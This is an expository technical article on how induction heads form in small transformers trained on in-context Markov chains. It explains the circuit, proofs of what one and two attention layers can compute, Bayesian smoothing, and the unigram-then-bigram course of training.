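# How induction heads form: solvable models and in-context learning of Markov chains

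## Induction heads and the task of predicting a Markov chain from its own sequence

An induction head is a small circuit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Dursley". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described the circuit after analyzing transformers with one and two layers. The circuit is a simple case of in-context learning, which uses information in the current sequence, whereas in-weights learning relies on associations stored in the network's weights during training.

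### How a transformer moves information

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model but are drawn from just two or three symbols in many experiments on induction heads. The network turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and usually adds a second vector, the positional embedding, that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Each position then has its own vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

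Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The score between position t and an earlier position s is the dot product of the query at t with the key at s. A causal mask rules out later positions, and a function called the softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to one:

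weight(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s) / [exp(q_t · k_1) + … + exp(q_t · k_t)]

The head sums the values with these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at t. The queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what gets copied. If a head can attend to eight positions and all eight scores are equal, each position gets a weight of 1/8 and the head takes a plain average of the values. If three positions score 5 and the other five score 0, the three get about 0.33 each and the other five share about 0.01.

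Language models alternate attention with feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. An induction head needs only attention.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one number per possible next token, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the matrices to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and infinite when it is zero.

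### The circuit, step by step

When a sequence contains A B and later ends in A, as in [… A B … A], the induction circuit predicts that B comes next. It uses one attention head in each of two layers.

The head in layer 1 is the previous-token head. Its attention depends only on position. At every position, it attends to the one just before and copies the identity of the token there into the residual stream. At B, the stream then holds the information that the current token is B and the previous token was A.

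The head in layer 2 is the induction head, and it chooses where to attend by matching content. At the final A, its query encodes the current token. Its keys encode each position's previous token, which layer 1 has written there, so the query for A matches the key at B. The head attends to B and copies B's identity forward, which raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues call the shift of the keys by one token the central trick.

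*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the induction mechanism needs two layers because B and the second A initially have no information in common. The query from the second A can't match anything at B until an earlier head has copied the first A into B's residual stream.

This account defines the induction head by its mechanism, which researchers can read from the weights of a small model but can barely read from those of a large one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that statistics from the training text can't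 help predict them. This test works for models of any size, but passing it does not prove that a previous-token head supplies the keys. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm that would also produce induction heads, available where the residual stream carries positional embeddings.

Olsson and colleagues also found that language models acquire these heads suddenly, in a short window early in training that they call the phase change. Observing a language model during training can show when this happens and what else changes at the same time, but it can't easily show why the loss drops abruptly rather than gradually. To explain that, one would like to write the loss as a formula in the weights and work out how gradient descent, the training procedure, changes them. Nobody can do this for billions of weights and text whose statistics nobody can write down. Researchers have therefore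 replaced the text with artificial sequences whose statistics are known, and the language model with a network small enough to analyse.

### The in-context Markov-chain task

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the chain has k states, a k × k table called the transition matrix describes it completely. The entry P_ij is the probability that state j follows state i, so each row sums to one. A typical chain also has a stationary distribution, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run.

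Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, turn such chains into a training task. For every training sequence, they draw a new transition matrix, draw the first token from that chain's stationary distribution, and let the chain generate the rest. The network predicts the next token at every position. Each row of the matrix comes from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which every list of k probabilities that sums to one is equally likely. With two states, A and B, the probabilities of going from A to B and from B to A are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Most of their experiments use two or three states and sequences of 100 tokens.

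Because the transition matrix is new for each sequence, memorizing transition probabilities doesn't help. The network never receives the matrix, so it must estimate the probabilities from the tokens so far. Even if it knew the matrix exactly, the next token would still be uncertain, which makes the task a little more like predicting language.

Other papers vary this setup. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, draw the last input token uniformly at random and score only the prediction that follows it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, draw a finite set of chains once and reuse them, so a network can also succeed by memorizing the chains and identifying which one generated the sequence. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) uses chains of order k, in which the next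 token depends on the last k tokens.

### Two predictors that count

The in-context unigram predictor uses only how often each token has appeared. If token j makes up n_j of the n tokens so far, its predicted probability is n_j / n. This is a sensible way to predict while ignoring order, because each token taken by itself follows the chain's stationary distribution. It isn't quite the best such predictor, which would combine the counts with prior knowledge of which stationary distributions are likely. Edelman and colleagues note that the stationary distributions of random matrices have no simple formula.

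The in-context bigram predictor uses pairs. Let i be the current token, c_ij the number of times that j has come right after i, and N_i the sum of these counts over all j. If the row of the transition matrix were known, the probability of the observed transitions out of i would be

P_i1^c_i1 × P_i2^c_i2 × … × P_ik^c_ik

Before seeing any data, all rows are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of the row after seeing the data is then proportional to this same product, which makes it a Dirichlet distribution with parameters c_ij + 1. The right prediction for the next token averages P_ij over everything the row could still be, and that average, the posterior mean, is

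(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

The formula is equivalent to counting as though each of the k possible transitions had already happened once before the sequence began. With no observations, it gives each one a probability of 1/k. As the number of observations grows, the effect of the extra counts shrinks toward zero.

Now take the sequence A B A B B A B A, with the last A as the current token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
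|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | A |
| Predecessor | – | A | B | A | B | B | A | B |
| Predecessor matches current A | | yes | | yes | | | yes | |

Four of the eight tokens are B, so the unigram predictor gives B a probability of 0.5. The current token, A, has occurred three times before, and B followed it each time. The bigram predictor therefore gives B a probability of (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. This is the mean of the posterior density 4p³, where p is the probability of going from A to B.

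The table also shows what an induction head does with this sequence. The second row shows what the tokens themselves provide, the third shows what the previous-token head adds, and the fourth marks the positions the induction head attends to. When several positions match, the induction head averages over them, so it outputs next-token frequencies. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head, to distinguish it from one that only copies a token. Nichani and colleagues write the output as the number of times the pair (current token, candidate) has occurred, divided by the number of times any token has followed the current token. Here that is 3/3, or 1.

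So the pure average gives 1, while the Bayesian answer is 0.8. The difference matters because if A came next, a predicted probability of zero for A would make the loss infinite. The pure average also ignores the amount of evidence. It gives 1 for both three matches out of three and thirty out of thirty, while the posterior mean rises from 0.8 to 0.97. On long sequences, both approach the true transition probability.

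The bigram formula is very slightly inexact. Edelman and colleagues note in their preprint that the formula treats the first token as a uniform draw, whereas their experiments draw it from the stationary distribution, so that token carries a little information about the matrix. In the running example, the exact posterior mean is about 0.78. The difference shrinks as the sequence gets longer, and the bigram predictor is still commonly called optimal.

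### What "the loss of the unigram strategy" means

Suppose that after A B A B B A B A the next token is B with probability 0.8. The unigram predictor gives both tokens probability 0.5, so its log loss is 0.69 whichever comes. The bigram predictor's log loss is 0.22 if B comes and 1.61 if A comes, for an expected loss of 0.50. Ignoring order therefore raises the expected loss by about 0.19 on this sequence.

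Averaging the losses of the unigram and bigram strategies over many sequences, each from its own chain, gives a fixed loss for each strategy. These losses do not depend on any network, so researchers can draw them as horizontal lines on a plot of a network's loss during training. A third line shows the loss of the uniform strategy, which gives every token a probability of 1/k. The lines are useful only if they are clearly separated. As the number of states grows, the stationary distribution of a random chain approaches the uniform distribution, so the unigram loss rises towards the uniform loss.

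Edelman and colleagues plot a variant of the loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true row of the matrix and the network's prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. In effect, it subtracts the part of the cross-entropy that even a predictor that knew the matrix could not avoid. The bigram strategy still scores above zero because it has to estimate the row.

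A network can match the unigram strategy's loss without counting tokens, because quite different predictors can have the same average loss. Edelman and colleagues therefore also compute the KL divergence between each strategy's prediction and the network's prediction on the same sequences. This is much stronger evidence because it compares the predictions themselves. Gibson and colleagues do the same with four reference predictors. Two of them, named after "1-point" and "2-point" statistics, correspond to the unigram and bigram predictors, and the other two assume knowledge of the finite set of training chains.

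### Two other synthetic tasks

In the Markov-chain task, all the information useful for prediction is in the sequence itself. English text also has regularities that hold across nearly all documents, such as "u" following "q", and a model benefits from storing these in its weights. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task with both kinds of regularity. Most transitions follow global bigrams, which are next-token probabilities shared by all training sequences, taken here from the character pairs in a small collection of Shakespeare with 65 distinct characters. But in each sequence, each of a few trigger tokens is always followed by one particular output token, and these output tokens are drawn again for every sequence. In one sequence, for example, "b" might follow every "a" and "s" every "t".

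A model can only guess the output that follows a trigger's first appearance, but from the second appearance on, a plain copying induction head always predicts it correctly. This design lets Bietti and colleagues measure the two kinds of learning separately, with one loss for ordinary tokens and another for outputs from the trigger's second appearance on.

The item-label task is even simpler. A sequence lists pairs, each an item and its label, and ends by repeating one of the items, as in "fig 3, plum 7, pear 1, plum". The correct answer is 7. Muşat and colleagues use random vectors for items and labels, so the network again has nothing about particular items to memorize. The induction head solves this task too. Layer 1 copies each item into the position of its label, and layer 2 matches the final item against these copies. Only one earlier position matches, so the head doesn't need to average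 over matches. The network makes a single prediction, at the end of the sequence, and Muşat and colleagues score it by squared error because the label is a vector.

All three tasks call for the same two-layer circuit, but they differ in the other ways a network can lower its loss before it forms that circuit. These differences affect how training proceeds, so a finding about timing from one task may not hold in another.

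### What makes a model solvable

A model is "solvable" here if researchers can write down how the loss changes with each weight and then work out, exactly or within proved bounds, where training takes the weights. This can't be done for an ordinary two-layer transformer, so they make several simplifications, each of which has a drawback.

One simplification is to merge the query and key matrices. Attention scores depend on them only through their product, so a single matrix can replace the pair without changing what the head can compute. Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that merging does change training. When two matrices are multiplied together, the gradient of each is proportional to the other, so if both start near zero, both learn slowly at first, while a merged matrix doesn't have this delay.

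Another simplification is to freeze parts of the network. Bietti and colleagues leave the embeddings and several of the value and output matrices at their random starting values and train only the rest. Edelman and colleagues use what they call the minimal model, where they fix the parts they aren't studying at the values the finished circuit needs and train only a list v and a k × k matrix W. The list v has one number for each distance back in the sequence, which determines how much layer 1 attends to the token at that distance. W determines how strongly layer 2, which has no softmax, responds to each pairing of the current token with a token retrieved by layer 1. With two states and 100 tokens, W has four numbers and v has about a hundred. Unlike random starting values, the fixed values in the minimal model are already part of the solution, so the model can explain only how v and W form.

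Nichani and colleagues, like Muşat and colleagues, use a disentangled transformer, which appends each layer's output to its input instead of adding the two as an ordinary transformer does. Each piece of information therefore keeps its own coordinates, which makes the weights easy to read. Nichani and colleagues prove that this network can compute the same functions as an ordinary attention-only transformer, though the two may still learn differently during training.

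Theorists also simplify the training procedure. They use the gradient of the population loss, the average loss over every sequence the task could generate, instead of a noisy estimate from a batch of examples. This gradient can be written exactly in terms of the task's probabilities. They often start all weights at zero, as an idealization of small random values. Many also replace the discrete steps of gradient descent with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, so that the weights obey differential equations.

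Much of the remaining simplification comes from symmetry. In the item-label task of Muşat and colleagues, rotating all the item vectors together leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, as does rotating all the labels or all the positional embeddings. The population gradient therefore can't favour any direction among them. Their network has 28D² weights for vectors of dimension D, or 28,672 for D = 32, but they prove that training from zero moves the weights along only 19 independent directions, whatever D is. Experiments then showed that three of the 19 suffice for the induction head, and they were able to bound the time each of those three takes to grow. Gibson and colleagues use a different symmetry in the Markov-chain task, where relabelling the states leaves the task unchanged.

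Only experiments can settle how much of this holds in an ordinary transformer, and the papers generally include them. Edelman and colleagues trained their minimal model alongside a full two-layer attention-only transformer and reported that the course of training stayed "remarkably similar". Muşat and colleagues trained their network once with all 19 directions free and once with only the three, and the induction head formed in much the same way, slightly sooner with three. This second comparison is narrower because both networks are already simplified.

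## Proofs by construction: what one and two attention layers can compute

One can prove that a transformer can act as an induction head by writing down all of its weights and checking the output. Such a proof by construction shows that a network of a given size is large enough. It doesn't show that a smaller one would fail, or that gradient descent would find those weights, a caveat that *What One Cannot, Two Can* states about its own construction. An impossibility proof covers every possible setting of the weights, including any that training might find.

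### Why one layer needs to be so large

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task strictly. At every position, the network must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this on all sequences of n tokens only if

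h × m × p ≥ constant × n

where h is the number of heads, m the dimension of the vectors and p the number of bits of precision. Three different tokens are enough for the bound to hold, and it allows any embeddings, any positional encodings and any processing of each position after the attention layer.

The proof uses the network to pass a message between two people. Alice holds a string of r bits, f_1 to f_r. Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. The only communication allowed is one message from Alice to Bob. It must have at least r bits, because with fewer, two different strings would share a message, and Bob would sometimes be wrong about a bit where they differ.

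Alice and Bob now build a sequence together:

e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_r f_r ?

Bob sets e_i, the token just before the bit he wants, to "?" and every other e to 0. If Alice holds 0 1 1 and Bob wants the middle bit, the sequence is 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?. The final "?" appears exactly once earlier, followed by the bit Bob wants, so a network that solves the task outputs that bit.

If the network has one layer, Alice and Bob can run it without Alice sending much. At the last position, each head takes a weighted average of values over the whole sequence. The value and the unnormalized weight at each position depend only on the token there, its place and the final query, which both of them know. Alice can therefore compute the weighted average over her own positions and send it to Bob with their total weight. Bob combines these with the average and total weight for his positions. Her message takes a number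 of bits proportional to m × p for each head, or h × m × p in total. Since it must contain at least r bits, and n is 2r + 1, the bound follows.

This strategy fails with a second layer. Once a previous-token head has run, the key at f_i contains e_i, which only Bob knows, so Alice can no longer summarize her positions by herself. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads and dimensions and precision that grows as log n, so the one-layer requirement is exponentially larger.

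The bound also applies to statistical induction heads. In Alice and Bob's sequence, "?" occurs only once before the end, so averaging over all matches gives the same result as copying the latest one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, mentions a similar communication argument showing that a small single layer can't recognize correctly nested brackets.

But this result describes how the required size grows, and only in the worst case. A network that fails only on rare sequences could still have a low average loss. The bound is also weak for short sequences. Edelman and colleagues trained networks with vectors of 16 numbers on sequences of 100 tokens. With one head and 32-bit numbers, h × m × p is 512, so the theorem does not exclude a one-layer solution at that size. Their one-layer networks did not get past the unigram strategy in training, but that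 evidence is separate from the theorem.

### The two-layer circuit, matrix by matrix

Edelman and colleagues prove that two layers suffice by writing out every weight matrix. Let V be the number of different tokens and k the order of the chain. Each position has a vector of 3V numbers, divided into three blocks for the current token, the previous token and the prediction. Each token is encoded as a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With two tokens, A is (1 0) and B is (0 1), so a position holding B starts as (0 1 | 0 0 | 0 0).

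| | Layer 1: previous-token head | Layer 2: induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Positional vectors, added to the keys | All ones in block 1 at distance one, zero at every other distance | Zero |
| Query matrix | Takes block 1, times a large number c | Takes block 1, times c |
| Key matrix | Zero | Moves block 2 into block 1 |
| Value matrix | Copies block 1 into block 2 | Copies block 1 into block 3 |

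In layer 1, the key matrix is zero, so the keys consist only of the positional vectors, which are all ones for the position just before the current one and zero for all others. The query is c times the one-hot vector of the current token, so its dot product with the key is c for the preceding position, whatever the token is, and 0 for the others. The network also divides scores by the square root of 3V, which a larger c makes up for. At position 8, a score of 9 is enough to give the predecessor 99.9% of the attention. The value matrix then writes the predecessor into block 2.

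In the running example, A B A B B A B A, the vector at position 2 is now (0 1 | 1 0 | 0 0), for a B preceded by an A. At the final A, it is (1 0 | 0 1 | 0 0).

Layer 2 compares the current token at the last position with the predecessor at every position. The query is c × (1 0). At positions 2, 4 and 7, the key is also (1 0), so the score is c. Positions with B as their predecessor score 0. For large c, the three matches each get a third of the attention. All three hold B, so the value matrix writes (0 1) into block 3. The output matrix reads that block, which contains the frequencies with which A and B have followed A.

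The construction needs two adjustments. First, position 1 has no predecessor, and under the causal mask its layer-1 head can attend only to itself, so it records A as its own predecessor. In the example, this creates a fourth match and gives B a frequency of 0.75 instead of 1. An extra positional term in layer 2 can suppress this position, and the error hardly matters on long sequences. Second, the circuit outputs frequencies, but the final softmax needs log probabilities as input. Applied to (0 1), the softmax gives B a probability of only 0.73. Edelman and colleagues propose multiplying the frequencies by a constant, and report that this approximation can come close to the Bayes-optimal loss in practice.

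The blocks work because each layer writes into space that was empty. A disentangled transformer guarantees this by appending outputs instead of adding them. It also merges the query and key matrices into one. Nichani and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer with the same number of layers and heads. One direction of the proof is easy, because a disentangled transformer is already an ordinary one with wider vectors. Each layer multiplies the width by one plus its number of heads. With two tokens and one head per layer, the vectors grow from 2 numbers to 4 and then 8.

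### How many heads and layers longer contexts need

For a chain of order k, the circuit must find the earlier positions whose k preceding tokens match the last k tokens, and average over the tokens at those positions. The running example ends in B A, so for k = 2 the relevant earlier pairs are at positions 2–3 and 5–6. B followed both times.

The obvious extension to chains of order k has k heads in layer 1. Head j copies the token j places back, and layer 2 adds up k comparisons. Nichani and colleagues use this design, which shows that k heads are enough but not that they are necessary. Edelman and colleagues trained networks with three heads per layer on chains of order 2 and reported that single-headed ones did not reach a low loss, which suggested that the number of heads had to grow with the order. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, then trained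 single-headed transformers for longer. With two layers these learned chains up to order 4, and with three layers up to order 8, the highest order tested.

Adding layers can reduce the number of heads needed. In an attention-only network with one head per layer, layer 1 can combine each token with the one before it. Layer 2 then combines each pair with the pair two places back, which covers four tokens, and every further layer doubles the window. Rajaraman and colleagues give the depth as log₂(k + 1), rounded up. For k = 1 this is a single layer, which the bound of Sanford and colleagues rules out for long sequences, so the formula seems to include only the layers that build the window and not the one that does the matching.

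They also prove that attention alone can't do much better if all layers before the last attend by position only, as previous-token heads do. Under this assumption, a two-layer network needs at least k − 2 heads in layer 1 to single out the full matches. For order 4 that means two heads, yet their trained two-layer networks succeeded with one. The assumption may not hold for the trained networks, since early attention depended somewhat on the input for larger k. Or the networks may also use their MLPs or layer normalization, which shifts and rescales each vector to a standard size.

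Layer normalization makes it possible to encode a whole context in one block. The encoding multiplies the one-hot vector of each of the k tokens by a different power of 2 and adds up the results. Different contexts always produce different sums, because every whole number has only one binary representation. A plain dot product can't reliably detect equal sums, since a longer vector can score higher than an identical one. Layer normalization gives all the vectors length one, so the dot product is largest exactly when they are identical. Rajaraman and colleagues use three layers with one head each. Layer 1 encodes the k tokens ending at each position, layer 2 encodes the k tokens before it, and layer 3 compares the layer 1 code at the end of the sequence with the layer 2 codes at all other positions.

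In *What One Cannot, Two Can*, Ekbote and colleagues reduce this to two layers. They first point out that two heads in layer 1 can compute both codes in parallel. They then remove one of those heads by having the MLP between the attention layers compute one code from the other.

Their codes use powers of 3, with the largest weight on the oldest token. In the running example with k = 2, the final position's two predecessors are B, with weight 3, and before that A, with weight 9. Attention turns these weights into shares of 0.25 and 0.75. The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the total and everything else less than one third, so the MLP can isolate it by subtracting a threshold and setting negative results to zero. The MLP then removes that token from the code and adds the current token with weight 1. Here it removes 9 for A and adds 1 for A, which leaves A with 1 and B with 3,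 the code for the last two tokens, B A. At position 4, the predecessors are A with weight 3 and B with weight 9. The proportions are again 1 to 3, so layer 2 finds a match, as it does at position 7.

| Attention layers | Heads in layer 1 | MLP and layer normalization | Numbers per vector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | k | No | (k + 2)V + k + 1 | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Grows as log₂ k | 1 | No | At most 2k(V + 1) + V | Rajaraman and colleagues |
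| 3 | 1 | Yes | Proportional to V | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 6V + 3 | *What One Cannot, Two Can* |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 6V + 3 | *What One Cannot, Two Can* |

In the last three constructions, the width doesn't depend on the order, but the required precision does. The weights include powers up to 3^k, and the bits per parameter grow in proportion to k. Ekbote and colleagues also trained a two-layer, single-headed transformer on chains of order 3. Its layer-1 attention rose steadily over the three preceding positions and was zero beyond them, as in the construction. This match is encouraging, but we can't tell from an attention pattern whether the MLP performs the subtraction.

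But an MLP can't replace the second attention layer. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a lower bound on the size of one-layer transformers that include MLPs and layer normalization. Such a transformer can compute the frequencies for order 3 to within 1/(3T) on all sequences of T tokens only if the number of heads plus the vector dimension grows almost in proportion to T.

### Finite attention scores and smoothing

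All of these constructions let the attention scores grow without limit, so that only full matches count. The output is then a pure frequency, which for B in the running example is 1 instead of the Bayesian 0.8. This problem gets worse at higher orders, because full matches become rarer. Five tokens form 25 pairs, so in a sequence of 32 tokens each pair occurs little more than once on average.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) works out what the circuit computes when the scores in layer 2 stay finite. It uses a disentangled transformer with k copying heads in layer 1 and one head in layer 2. For each earlier position, layer 2 compares the k tokens before it with the last k tokens of the sequence. Each place r where they match adds a number β_r to the position's score. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a position's weight grows exponentially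 with its overlap.

Let M be a set of places, and let N_M be the number of positions that agree at exactly those places. N_M(m) counts those among them that hold token m, and |β|_M is the sum of β_r over M. The predicted probability of m is then

P(m) = [e^κ / V + Σ_M e^(|β|_M) N_M(m)] / [e^κ + Σ_M e^(|β|_M) N_M]

The sums run over every possible M, including the empty set. The terms with κ come from an optional beginning-of-sequence token and are zero without it.

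For order 1, a position either matches or doesn't. In A B A B B A B A, the three matches all hold B. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 8 do not match, and they hold A, B, A and A. Position 1 has no predecessor, and the construction leaves it out. Without a beginning-of-sequence token,

P(B) = (3e^β + 1) / (3e^β + 4)

At β = 0, all seven positions count equally, and the result is 4/7, or 0.57. As β grows, the result approaches 1. At β = ln 4, it is 13/16, or 0.81, close to the Bayesian 0.8.

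The value ln 4 comes from an approximate rule that D'Angelo and colleagues derive for imitating the Bayesian predictor, which adds a pseudo-count α to each token's count. For order 1 and a sequence of T tokens, the rule is e^β = 1 + (T − 2)/(αV). With α = 1 and V = 2, e^β is 4 for 8 tokens and 50 for 100 tokens. Attention should be sharper on longer sequences because the frequencies are more reliable.

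Writing e^β as 1 + γ shows what the circuit is mixing:

P(B) = (3γ + 4) / (3γ + 7)

This is a weighted average of the bigram frequency, 3/3, and the unigram frequency over the seven positions, 4/7. The bigram frequency has weight 3γ/(3γ + 7), which is 9/16 at β = ln 4, where γ = 3.

Older language models, which predicted words from counts of short word sequences, used the same kind of average. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing blends the frequencies of all orders up to k, with shares chosen in advance. In the attention circuit, the shares depend on the sequence. More full matches raise the share of the highest order, and if there are none, the prediction uses only the lower orders. The circuit also counts partial matches with gaps. For k = 2, a position gets extra weight if it matches only the older of the two tokens, whereas Jelinek–Mercer smoothing gives no extra weight for that match.

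A beginning-of-sequence token provides a different kind of smoothing. Many language models place such a token before every text. In the construction, its vector is an equal mixture of all tokens, so its score is the same κ whatever the current context, and attention to it adds equally to every token's probability. If κ is set to kβ + ln(αV) and β then grows without limit, the prediction becomes

(matches followed by m + α) / (all matches + αV)

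This is the Bayesian formula for a transition matrix with independent rows. In the running example with α = 1, the beginning-of-sequence token gets 2/5 of the attention and each match gets 1/5. The probability of B is 3/5 plus half of 2/5, which is 0.8. Attention scores can therefore be as sharp as in the earlier constructions, and the circuit still never predicts a probability of zero.

### Do trained networks smooth in this way?

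D'Angelo and colleagues tested the formula on chains of order 2 with five tokens, using two priors over the transition probabilities. Under the independent prior, the probabilities that follow each of the 25 pairs are drawn separately from a uniform distribution, so what follows one pair can't help predict what follows another. Under the hierarchical prior, pairs that end in the same token have similar probabilities, because each draw is centred on a distribution belonging to that last token. Those distributions are themselves centred on a common one. A predictor that has rarely seen the pair A B can then learn something from what followed other pairs ending in B.

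The experiments compared three kinds of network. The first took its weights from the construction, except for the β values, which were either trained or set by the rule. The second was a disentangled transformer with all its weights trainable. The third was a standard two-layer transformer with 64-dimensional vectors, an MLP and layer normalization. Training ran for a million steps, with the loss computed only on the prediction after the last token. The networks were evaluated by the KL divergence of their predictions from the true transition probabilities.

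Under the independent prior, the construction with β = 100 did as badly on short sequences as pure counting. With β set by the rule, it came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, as did trained networks. Adding a beginning-of-sequence token brought even the version with β = 100 close to the optimum. Under the hierarchical prior, a fixed pseudo-count is no longer optimal. All three kinds of network performed about equally well, and all beat every fixed pseudo-count that D'Angelo and colleagues tried. In this test, the construction matched the fully trained networks with only two trainable numbers, β_1 and β_2.

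Similar predictions could come from a different mechanism, so they also examined the attention. On the hierarchical task, the trained networks, including the standard transformer, had one layer-1 head that copied the previous token and another that copied the token before that. Layer 2 gave most weight to full matches and some to partial ones, even when a beginning-of-sequence token was available. This is good evidence that the formula describes what small trained transformers do, but weaker evidence about how the circuit forms, because at least one network whose weights they display, trained without a beginning-of-sequence token, started with its layer-1 heads already set to copy.

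Training on the hierarchical task also made β_1 larger than β_2, so agreement on the most recent token counted for more than agreement on the older one. This fits the prior, in which only pairs with the same most recent token share a parent distribution. D'Angelo and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, not a proof, and leave open which values of β minimize the loss under either prior.

Symmetry can explain why layer 2 tests tokens for equality. Renaming the tokens leaves the task unchanged, and gradient flow preserves this symmetry if the starting point has it. In the two-layer setup, the comparison between copied tokens can then depend only on whether they are the same. The symmetry does not determine how strongly a match should count, or whether training makes it count at all.

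## Training experiments on Markov chains: from uniform guesses to unigrams to bigrams

Two attention layers can represent the bigram solution, but training might not find it. Edelman and colleagues tested this with two-layer attention-only transformers that had one head per layer, vectors of 16 numbers, and relative positional encodings, which depend on how far back a token is. They trained the networks on sequences of 100 tokens in batches of 64, using AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Training used the predictions at every position, but the measurements used only the prediction at the end of the sequence.

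Edelman and colleagues tracked the KL divergence of the model's prediction from the true row of the transition matrix (the test loss) and from each strategy's prediction (the distance to that strategy). With two states, the test loss is about 0.21 for uniform guessing and, after 100 tokens, about 0.09 for unigrams and 0.01 for bigrams. About two fifths of the improvement from uniform guessing to bigrams therefore comes from using token order.

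### Two drops with a plateau between them

At the start of training, the networks gave every token about the same probability. The test loss then fell quickly to the level of the unigram strategy and improved only slightly for a long time. In the main run with three states, the loss dropped again after roughly 90,000 sequences, to close to the level of the bigram strategy.

During the plateau, the network's distance to the unigram strategy was close to zero and clearly smaller than its distance to the bigram strategy, which confirms that the match with the unigram line isn't a coincidence. At the second drop, the distance to the bigram strategy fell while the distance to the unigram strategy rose. Edelman and colleagues repeated the three-state run with ten random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the data. All ten networks went through the same stages, though the length of the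 plateau varied.

Edelman and colleagues trained single-layer networks on about a million sequences, eight times as many as the two-layer networks needed. These networks reached the unigram loss but did not noticeably improve on it, with or without MLPs and with either absolute or relative positional encodings. This fits the idea that the second drop in loss requires a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in the next. It doesn't prove that a single layer of this size would never learn the bigram strategy, and a similar negative result for longer contexts was later reversed with more training.

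### Attention before and after the second drop

One of the example sequences in the paper, with letters in place of its three digits, is

A B C B A C C A A A B C B B C

Each token occurs five times, so the unigram strategy gives each a probability of 1/3, as uniform guessing does. The last token, C, has occurred four times before, followed by B, C, A and B. The bigram strategy therefore gives B a probability of (2 + 1) / (4 + 3), or 0.43, and A and C 0.29 each.

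Early in training, both layers spread their attention evenly over this sequence. By the end, each position in layer 1 attended to the one before it, and in layer 2 the final C attended to the four tokens that had followed earlier Cs. These patterns match the two heads of the construction. The change coincided with the second drop in the loss.

An attention map for a single sequence could be unrepresentative. Rajaraman and colleagues later trained a similar network on a first-order chain and averaged the layer 1 attention over 100 sequences of 128 tokens. At nearly every position, the head attended only to the previous token, and the pattern barely varied between sequences. This is good evidence that the head selects tokens by position, as a previous-token head should.

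Layer 1 also changed before the second drop, while the loss was still nearly flat. In their February 2024 preprint, Edelman and colleagues plotted how strongly layer 1 weighted each distance back. With two states, after 64,000 sequences, the weights at short distances alternated, favouring tokens an odd number of places back, although only the token one place back is useful for the final solution. These weights were still tiny compared with the final weight on the previous token. The preprint derives the same alternation from the gradients of the minimal model, while the conference version says only that a careful analysis should recover it. During the plateau, then, the network was already beginning to distinguish distances, but this hardly affected its predictions.

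### Does the unigram solution delay the bigram solution?

Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains in two ways to investigate whether the network needs the unigram solution as an intermediate step or might learn faster without it.

The preprint's experiments used chains with two states, A and B. Let x be the probability that A follows A, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let y be the probability that A follows B. The value of y is drawn from within 0.2 of a centre that can lie anywhere between x and 1 − x. If the centre is x, A is about equally likely after either token, so the sequence resembles repeated tosses of a biased coin and counting tokens is nearly the best strategy. If the centre is 1 − x, the rows of the transition matrix mirror each other. Each token then makes up about half of a long sequence, so token frequencies are useless for prediction.

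They trained networks at several points on this scale and tested all of them on the original distribution of chains, so that every network had the same test. The networks learned faster and without a long plateau when unigrams carried little information.

But the strength of the bigram pattern also varies along this scale. The average difference between x and y, which measures how much the current token matters, is about 0.1 at the end where unigrams are nearly optimal and about 0.5 at the end where they are useless, compared with 0.33 in the original task. So the networks that learned fastest also had the strongest bigram pattern in their training data. They may have learned sooner for that reason, whether or not unigrams were a distraction.

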